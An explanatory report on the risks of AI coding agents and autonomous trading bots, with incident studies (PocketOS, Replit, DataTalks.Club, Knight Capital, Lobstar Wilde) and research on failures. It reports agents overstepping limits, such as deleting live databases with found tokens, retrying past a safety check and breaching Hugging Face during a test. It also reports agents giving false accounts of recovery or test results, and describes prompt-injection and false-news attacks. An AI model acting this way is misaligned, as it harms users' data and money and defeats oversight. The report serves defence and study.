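# Governing and securing AI coding agents and autonomous trading bots on live systems

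## What coding agents and trading bots are allowed to do

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and changing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and calling outside services. Programmers use coding agents to write, repair and deploy software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A trading bot is software that decides on and sends orders to buy or sell financial assets without a person approving each one. Many follow fixed rules. A trading agent is a trading bot whose decisions come from a language model.

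Coding agents and trading bots can act on live systems, where changes affect real data, customers or money. A shop's order database is live, unlike the copy a developer uses to test changes. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent's wrong command can immediately delete files, and a trading bot's wrong order can immediately buy shares.

### One coding task, step by step

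A developer might ask Claude Code to fix a program's failing tests, which check whether the software behaves as intended. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for and read the relevant source files, edit the code and run the tests again.

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call. A request for a shell command specifies the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.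 The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. The turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls, ends when the model replies with a message instead of another tool request.

The prompt grows with every step, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so late in a long task, the prompt may no longer include a restriction that the developer typed at the start.

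A coding agent runs each command under the developer's own account. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also describes coding agents as working with the user's permissions. Those permissions often extend well beyond the developer's machine, because developers keep credentials on it. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, such as a key that lets the developer's computer change a company's website.

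The folder in which the developer starts the agent is a weak boundary. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a practitioner's guide that its author checked against Anthropic's documentation, points out that an approved shell command can write anywhere the account running it can. Soldani therefore warns against opening a home directory, which holds all of a user's personal files, as a project. His concern is the blast radius, meaning everything a single wrong action could damage given the agent's access. An agent with access to a home directory can delete family photographs while tidying up code. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. For example, an agent that corrects spelling on a web page gets access to that page's files but not the password to the customer database.

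The loop is also vulnerable to what the tools return. File contents, error messages and web pages all enter the same prompt as the developer's request, and a stranger may have written them. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a downloaded project might include a notes file that tells the agent to send the developer's keys to an outside address. NVIDIA's security team treats prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents. It says attackers can plant such text in places such as project histories, proposed code changes and the instruction files that come with many projects.

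An agent's settings determine whether a person reviews a command before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Recent versions default to an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user.

### One trade, step by step

A simple trading bot might have one rule, to buy 100 shares of a company if the price falls to $50. It receives market data, a stream of current prices, from an exchange or a data vendor and compares each price with its rule. When the price hits $50, the bot sends an order to a broker, a firm with access to the exchange. The order names the share, the quantity and the highest acceptable price. The broker receives it through a programming interface, which accepts instructions from software instead of a person at a screen. A credential identifies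 the customer's account.

The broker's computers then apply pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on an order's size, price, rate or effect on exposure. Exposure is the value of the positions a trader holds. For example, 100 shares at $50 make an exposure of $5,000, so a 10 per cent fall in price costs their owner $500. An order that passes the checks goes to the exchange, which matches it with somebody else's offer to sell. The bot receives a report of the trade, updates its record of what it holds and goes back to monitoring prices. Settlement, the handover of shares for money, normally takes place one business day after the trade for American shares.

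Large firms put far more steps between receiving a price and placing an order. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, gives the example of a currency dealer. The dealer's system takes in prices, its own positions and news. Models predict prices, weigh the dealer's risk and estimate what a trade would cost. Algorithms then set the prices that clients see and choose how, where and when to trade. Before any trade goes out, automatic controls that run independently of the AI models check it against limits on position, size and price. A bad forecast can still produce a bad order, but the limits cap how much the firm can lose by it.

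### Rules, language models and advice

A rule-based bot does what its programmer wrote, including any mistakes, and its owner can read the code to find out why it sent an order. A trading agent works more like the coding agent above. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution in which the result of each trade informs later decisions. Such an agent might read an earnings report, retrieve notes on an earlier trade, write out the case for buying and issue the order. The survey contrasts these agents with conventional prediction models, which forecast a price or return but don't make the trading decision.

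Many trading systems contain a language model without being trading agents. In FMSB's currency example, language models turn news and analysts' reports into a signal of market mood, and ordinary algorithms do the trading. Other bots use no language model and learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to whatever earned a reward before. Brokers handle orders from all these systems the same way, applying the same size limit whether a fixed rule or a language model's reasoning produced the order.

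Assistants that only advise differ from all of these because they cannot act on their own. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code distinguishes agentic coding, in which the software reads files, runs commands and makes changes, from chat assistants whose text the user must apply by hand. Similarly, a program that summarises company accounts or recommends a purchase cannot trade, and a person has to place the order. Bad advice can still do damage, but only if a person acts on it. FMSB worries about traders who rely on AI summaries without using their own judgement.

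### Authority, speed and reversibility

The harm an agent can do depends on what authority its owner gives it, how fast it acts, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

A trading bot's brokerage account sets a fairly clear limit on its authority. The bot can place and cancel orders in the markets that the account covers, up to the money and credit in it. A coding agent inherits whatever access its user has accumulated over the years. NVIDIA notes that developers' machines often hold a wide range of secrets, including access tokens in project folders and keys that open other systems. Few developers could list all of these from memory, so they often give an agent more access than they realize.

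A rule-based bot can react within thousandths of a second. A language model takes much longer to produce an answer, and FMSB gives this delay as the reason the currency dealer keeps language models several steps away from the market. Coding agents have the same delay, which in principle gives a person time to step in, but it offers less protection in practice because one command can delete a whole directory almost instantly and many users no longer watch one agent at a time. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports that about half of Codex users keep more than one task running at once, up from less than a third in mid-April. Claude Code can split a job among as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run, according to Soldani's reading of the documentation.

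Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says the copies cover only files, so actions on databases, outside services and deployed software cannot be undone this way. No one can recall a secret once it has left the machine; the owner can only cancel the key and issue a new one. A trading bot can withdraw an order that has not yet been filled. A completed trade normally stands, but the owner can close the position by making the opposite trade. If the bot bought 100 shares at $50 by mistake and the price has since fallen to $48, selling them costs $200 plus fees.

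Trading losses are measured in money, so a bot can be given a numerical limit, such as no order above $10,000. Because its orders pass through a broker, the broker can apply that limit to all of them in one place. Coding agents can't be limited this way because shell commands have no common unit of harm. The same command that clears out a scratch folder can erase a company's records on a live server, and you can't tell from its wording which it will do.

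Shell commands have no single checkpoint either. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but according to NVIDIA, it can't see or control what other programs do once the command launches them. A sandbox catches more because it uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict which files and network addresses a program can reach. But Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

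Money does not measure everything that can go wrong in a market. FMSB describes a hypothetical bot that is rewarded for executing trades well and learns that it does better by placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them. Each order could pass a size check even though the pattern amounts to market manipulation. FMSB presents this as a conceptual possibility and reports no actual case, but it is a good reason not to treat a cap on order size as complete protection.

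### How widely people use them

Coding agents have spread quickly. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that between 22.2 and 28.7 per cent had adopted one. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that, in a handful of large organisations, about 60 per cent of recent projects had adopted agents, compared with 14.7 per cent of older ones. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found written instructions for agents in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active projects, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular.

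These counts probably miss some use, since Claude Code lets users turn off the line that credits it in a project's history. They also cover only GitHub, and a trace in the code does not show whether the agent could reach a live system.

Surveys and company figures are rougher. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of respondents to an April 2026 survey used AI agents at work every day, up from 14 per cent in 2025, but the two figures come from different surveys and the question covered any kind of work. Help Net Security reported that Codex had 5 million weekly users in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. By late August, OpenAI's head of Codex claimed more than 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Part of that increase may reflect a difference in what was counted, because a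 similar figure that CNBC obtained from inside OpenAI combines coding and general work agents.

Trading firms have long used automation, but AI agents are new to trading. FMSB writes that many firms already leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes. Yet it found no market-facing AI that runs with full autonomy, and as of February 2026 it was not aware of firms using generative AI, the family that includes language models, to trade directly. *Agents of change*, a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026), says that when trading firms let AI work on its own, they mostly give it research and other less risky support work, though this could soon change. Breeden's source is the FMSB review, so the speech is not independent evidence of current use. The review relies on conversations with FMSB's own members, established firms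 with some interest in showing that their present controls are enough.

Other evidence supports this, though each piece is weak. *AI in capital markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes large-scale use of AI trading agents as still to come. An investment manager quoted in The DESK's *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (2026) said he could not face clients and tell them that ChatGPT had decided how to trade their money. Academic work is well ahead of practice. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, 80 tested systems that issue trades, but such tests include replays of past prices, with no real money at stake.

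Private individuals have no clients, and some retail products now let a customer's own AI agent place orders. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) opens with Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer in Pennsylvania who built a trading agent after burning out from trading options around his day job. In its first week, the agent did not chase a jump in Nvidia's share price and avoided an estimated loss of $10,000, but a week is far too short a record to judge it by.

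## How coding agents cause damage

An agent may delete a database because it misread a request or because it followed an attacker's instructions. The result looks the same, but the cause determines which protection would have helped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager, make an honest mistake, be manipulated by prompt injection, or run on a model that is pursuing a goal of its own.

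### Four causes of a harmful action

An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but takes steps the user would not have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behaviour. In one case, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment (the release of new software into use), and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. Such actions are hard to catch because each one looks like reasonable problem-solving.

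An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what it is changing. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy and empty it. In one entry in Anthropic's log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Unlike an overeager agent, which exceeds its authority even when it has the facts right, a mistaken agent may have had permission for what it was trying to do but did it to the wrong thing. Many real cases involve both overeagerness and mistakes.

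Both causes are well documented. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions to test the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode. It doesn't say how many sessions it searched, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such actions occur.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies the agent's goal. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted prompt injection as a cause in 21. Some of these attacks leaked secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the user's machine. The 290 reports include attacks that researchers only demonstrated, so the 21 may not all have had victims. But the paper also cites recent attacks on coding agents through compromised software packages. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that a hostile repository could make Claude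 Code and Codex run malicious code (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*).

Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see the fourth cause, a model with its own goal, in practice. Incidents later that year make this harder to rely on. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. On that account, no outsider had given them this aim, and breaking into another company goes far beyond ordinary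 overeagerness. Still, the aim grew out of the test, so the incident doesn't establish that the model had a lasting goal of its own.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration suggests an honest mistake about which targets belonged to the test. Both companies were testing hacking ability at the time, a very different task from fixing a customer's website.

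The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Unrequested actions include those of systems that were merely overeager, so the total doesn't show how many of these systems were working against their users.

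### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Because he posted on the 25th, some reports, including Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), imply that the deletion happened that day. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the 24th, which matches Crane's "yesterday afternoon".

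PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud provider. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the software for testing changes, when it came across a credential that did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.

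To do that, the agent needed a token that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says he didn't know it could also be used to delete storage.

The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored its backups in the same place, so the request deleted those too. Crane says this all took nine seconds.

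Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. But the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms piece together bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data. By the time of his post, Crane's customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing, although Chandler describes the incident as more than 30 hours of downtime.

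Railway recovered the data that weekend. According to Leib, Crane and Cooper both said publicly that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. It had taken about two days to start, and Railway told Chandler that much of the delay came from a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the case. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full.

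The deletion combines two of the causes Anthropic identifies. The agent was overeager when it looked for another token after a credential failed and when it deleted storage that nobody had mentioned. It also seems to have been mistaken about the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

That reply is weak evidence, though many headlines treated it as a confession. Live Science points out that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents may tell users what they want to hear. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers only commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and the deletion was a web request to Railway. The request and the location of the token are much better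 evidence because they don't depend on the agent's account of itself.

### What would have prevented the loss

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, including the way Railway stored backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), he blames Railway more than the agent. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He accepts that Railway's interface made the deletion too easy, but he disagrees with Crane about the token and the backups.

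Crane says every Railway token carries full rights. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project, but the token on Crane's machine covered the whole account. He admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped this deletion. But Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, presumably for the live service, and a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live volume. Crane therefore wants tokens limited by operation as well, so that a token for managing web addresses cannot access storage. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this detailed only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf.

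Crane also wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. An approval by text message would probably have worked, because a person would have seen the request before the deletion. Another of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, looks much weaker, because an agent that can find a token and write a deletion request can also type a name.

The best single change would have been a delay before deletion. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API removed them at once. If the API had applied the same delay to the volume and its backups, Crane could have reversed the deletion even though the agent made the same mistake with the same token. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had almost the full 48 hours left. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added this delay. The delay would not have prevented a short interruption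 to the service, and it wouldn't help against a leaked secret.

Crane believed that the only copies of the data had disappeared with the volume, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who don't set up backups, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable. If so, the data was always recoverable, but neither Crane nor the staff who first dealt with him knew that.

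Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and Leib had asked both for comment. According to Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, the company's guardrails can stop commands that would alter or destroy live systems, but they did not stop this one. Without Cursor's account, it is unclear whether the guardrails were switched off, failed to recognise a web request as a deletion, or did not apply to this kind of command.

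### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by the online coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin said on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes. Replit's service had given the agent access to the live database, so it did not have to search for a token as the agent at PocketOS had. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases.

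With that separation, Lemkin's agent would have deleted only a test copy. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but the token in the unrelated file let the agent act outside it.

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site for online data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, blames himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and decided to run it on the same setup as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

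Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform on the new machine, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started to build them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

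Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the missing state file, to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them the same way would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

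The command removed the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform. It also removed the automatic snapshots, which are copies of the database at particular moments. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion.

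Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but in Grigorev's account the cleanup command applied to everything, including the live database, because the old state file had been restored. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the database, and the same command could not have deleted it.

The agent at DataTalks.Club made a mistake while doing a job its user had assigned. It had not searched for a forbidden credential, and it told Grigorev which command it was about to use. A narrower token would have been difficult to design because the cleanup required permission to delete cloud resources. A separate AWS account for the new website would have kept the course platform out of the agent's reach. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would have given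 Grigorev another chance to notice the mistake.

Grigorev has since switched on that protection and created backups that Terraform does not manage. He writes that he also no longer lets Claude Code run commands or write files in his Terraform work. It can help prepare a plan, but he reviews it and then runs any commands himself. This contradicts Chandler's claim that none of the precautions changed how Grigorev uses the agent.

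### What users report

These three cases became famous partly because their owners wrote about them well. Zhong and colleagues studied a broader set of 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 agent products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub pages where users report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

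Zhong and colleagues classed 158 of 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

Overwriting accounted for 44 per cent of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, deletion for 39 per cent and leaked secrets for 17 per cent. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not mark the tilde as part of a file name, so the shell interpreted it as shorthand for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that instead.

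In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent, and in the remaining 11 per cent it made false claims, such as inventing test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call these claims lies, but a user's report can show only that a statement was false, not whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. Lemkin's experience with the rollback shows why users should check the files and backups before believing the agent.

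Users could not fully recover from the damage in 40 per cent of the reports that recorded the outcome. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent, often with a single Git command, and took considerable work in the other 29 per cent. Git can restore only what a developer has saved in it, which leaves out recent edits and most personal documents.

The researchers also looked for causes, and many reports had more than one. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases. Most often, in 130 reports, it did something that did not match what the user wanted. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another had permission to delete only the files it had created but deleted all of the project's code. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of these the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt while shortening a long session.

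Much of the problem lay outside the model, as it did at PocketOS. The harness contributed to 218 reports, more than the model did. Some harnesses blocked their own file-deletion tool but let the agent delete the same file with a shell command. The user's role in approving actions contributed to 105 reports, including 80 in which the agent could act without asking.

Zhong and colleagues do not sort their cases by Anthropic's four causes, but the 50 reports in which the model went beyond the scope of its task come closest to overeagerness. No category covers a model pursuing its own goal, so the study provides no evidence on whether that happens.

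The percentages also describe what people choose to report, which may differ from what agents usually do. Someone who loses a whole drive has more reason to write about it than someone who restores one file in a minute, so the 40 per cent figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent. Silent leaks are probably undercounted, because a user who never notices a stolen key can't report it. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these numbers don't show which is safer, because nobody knows how many tasks each had completed. The study also concentrates on files on the user's own machine, while the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club databases were on a cloud provider's servers.

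## How trading bots lose money and disturb markets

Trading bots can do harm in four ways. Faulty software can send orders that nobody intended. A bot can make a bad decision and carry it out correctly. False information can lead a bot into trades that hurt its owner. And many bots can react to the same event at once, so that their combined trades move the price sharply even though each trade is too small to matter alone.

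A check that stops one of these failures may miss another. A broker can catch some software faults by comparing the orders its system sends with the orders its customers placed. But if a customer's bot sells everything because of a false news report, the orders will match and the comparison will show no fault.

### Faulty software at Knight Capital

The standard example of faulty trading software is the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, which involved no AI. Knight, a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August after a mistake in a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

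Knight's SMARS program filled each customer's order, the "parent" order, by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. A function in SMARS called Power Peg used a counter to detect when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

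In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a setting that told SMARS which function to run. Knight installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

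Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, the eighth server used Power Peg to process 212 customer orders. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions but did not pass them to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. An SEC press release (2013) reports more than 4 million orders, but the legal document gives 4 million as the number of completed trades.

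Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because orders reaching those servers now started Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

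Several checks could have limited the loss. SMARS did not compare the orders it sent with those it had received. Knight had a price control, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A cap on the size of each order would probably not have helped, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares and the problem was their total. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS from sending more orders when the account went over it.

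Senior staff at Knight saw the position growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the new shares came from because the account held shares from several sources. Their main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies.

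The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have been more useful, because it would also have stopped faults that nobody had thought to check for. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

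### Bad decisions carried out correctly

A bad order can come from a person or from a bot whose software is working normally. In 2022, a Citigroup trader entered an order far larger than he intended. According to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money*, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X in February 2026, within three days of going live, and instead sent all the cryptocurrency it held. The report says an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, funded it with $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes.

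Boston 25 News attributes this to the agent misreading an instruction. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the bot's creator, pashpashpash, gives a more specific explanation. The agent had lost its memory of earlier events and was working in a new session when a stranger asked it for about $320 to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of a token to give him, but checked its balance after the purchase instead of before. The wallet held 52 million tokens, nearly all from an earlier gift. The agent apparently mistook the whole balance for its new purchase and sent all of it.

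The transfer itself worked as ordered. A fixed limit on the value of any one gift would have stopped it, whatever figure the agent was using for its balance.

The loss depends on how you value the tokens. The bot's estimate was about $250,000, its creator's was $450,000, and that of SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, was about $441,000. SolanaFloor also reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The $40,000 is a better guide to what the owner could have raised by selling quickly.

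This was a gift rather than a trade, so the mistake was obvious. An ordinary trading loss is harder to classify, because sensible decisions can lose money too. The customer usually bears the loss either way. According to a review by the financial comparison site Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, the terms for AI trading agents at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The American insurance scheme for brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not trading losses.

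### Manipulated inputs

A trading agent relies on news, prices, its instructions and records of what it owns, and someone can tamper with any of them. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one of these inputs is false. It used an adaptive agent, which decided which tools to use and when, and a procedural agent, which followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each began with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in a replay of one October's prices.

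| Altered input | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 0.91% and 0.99% in separate tests |
| False news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Reversed cues in the agent's instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| False trades in its stored history | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False report of its current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The adaptive agent earned 7.81 per cent without a news feed and 11.59 per cent with genuine news. Compared with genuine news, false news cut its return by more than half. But news led the agent to take more risk even when the stories were true. Its largest single holding rose from 39 per cent of the portfolio without news to 80 per cent with genuine news and 77 per cent with false news.

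The results from Yan and colleagues do not establish their claim that fixed stages partly protected the procedural agent from false news. The false-news comparison includes no clean run, and the agent earned 5.83 per cent with false news but less than 1 per cent in the clean runs from the other tests.

Changing the adaptive agent's instructions had a clearer effect. When its cues about when to buy and sell were reversed, it made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point put almost its entire portfolio into one stock.

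The false reports of holdings caused the largest loss. Yan and colleagues told the procedural agent that it always held a certain amount of a stock, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. The agent's short position grew while prices rose, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. They told the adaptive agent that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. Its decisions were wrong, but it earned more than it had without interference because the market happened to rise. The return over one month is therefore a poor measure of the damage from tampering.

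The attacks also require very different levels of access. Anyone can publish a false story, but altering an agent's instructions or records means getting into its software or the services it depends on. A trading firm can protect its own records much more easily than it can prevent others from publishing false news.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, respond to false news. Each model was given 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every description it held 300 shares and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their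 shares.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models always sold in response to a fake press release like the one that cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. They differed on a false report of an attack on the White House, which was posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna nearly always held, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation.

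The original tweet named Barack Obama, and when his name was left in, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time. Its caution seems to have come from training data about the event rather than from an assessment of whether the claim was plausible. This is a serious problem for any test on historical data, since a model trained on accounts of an event can look much more careful than it would be with fresh news.

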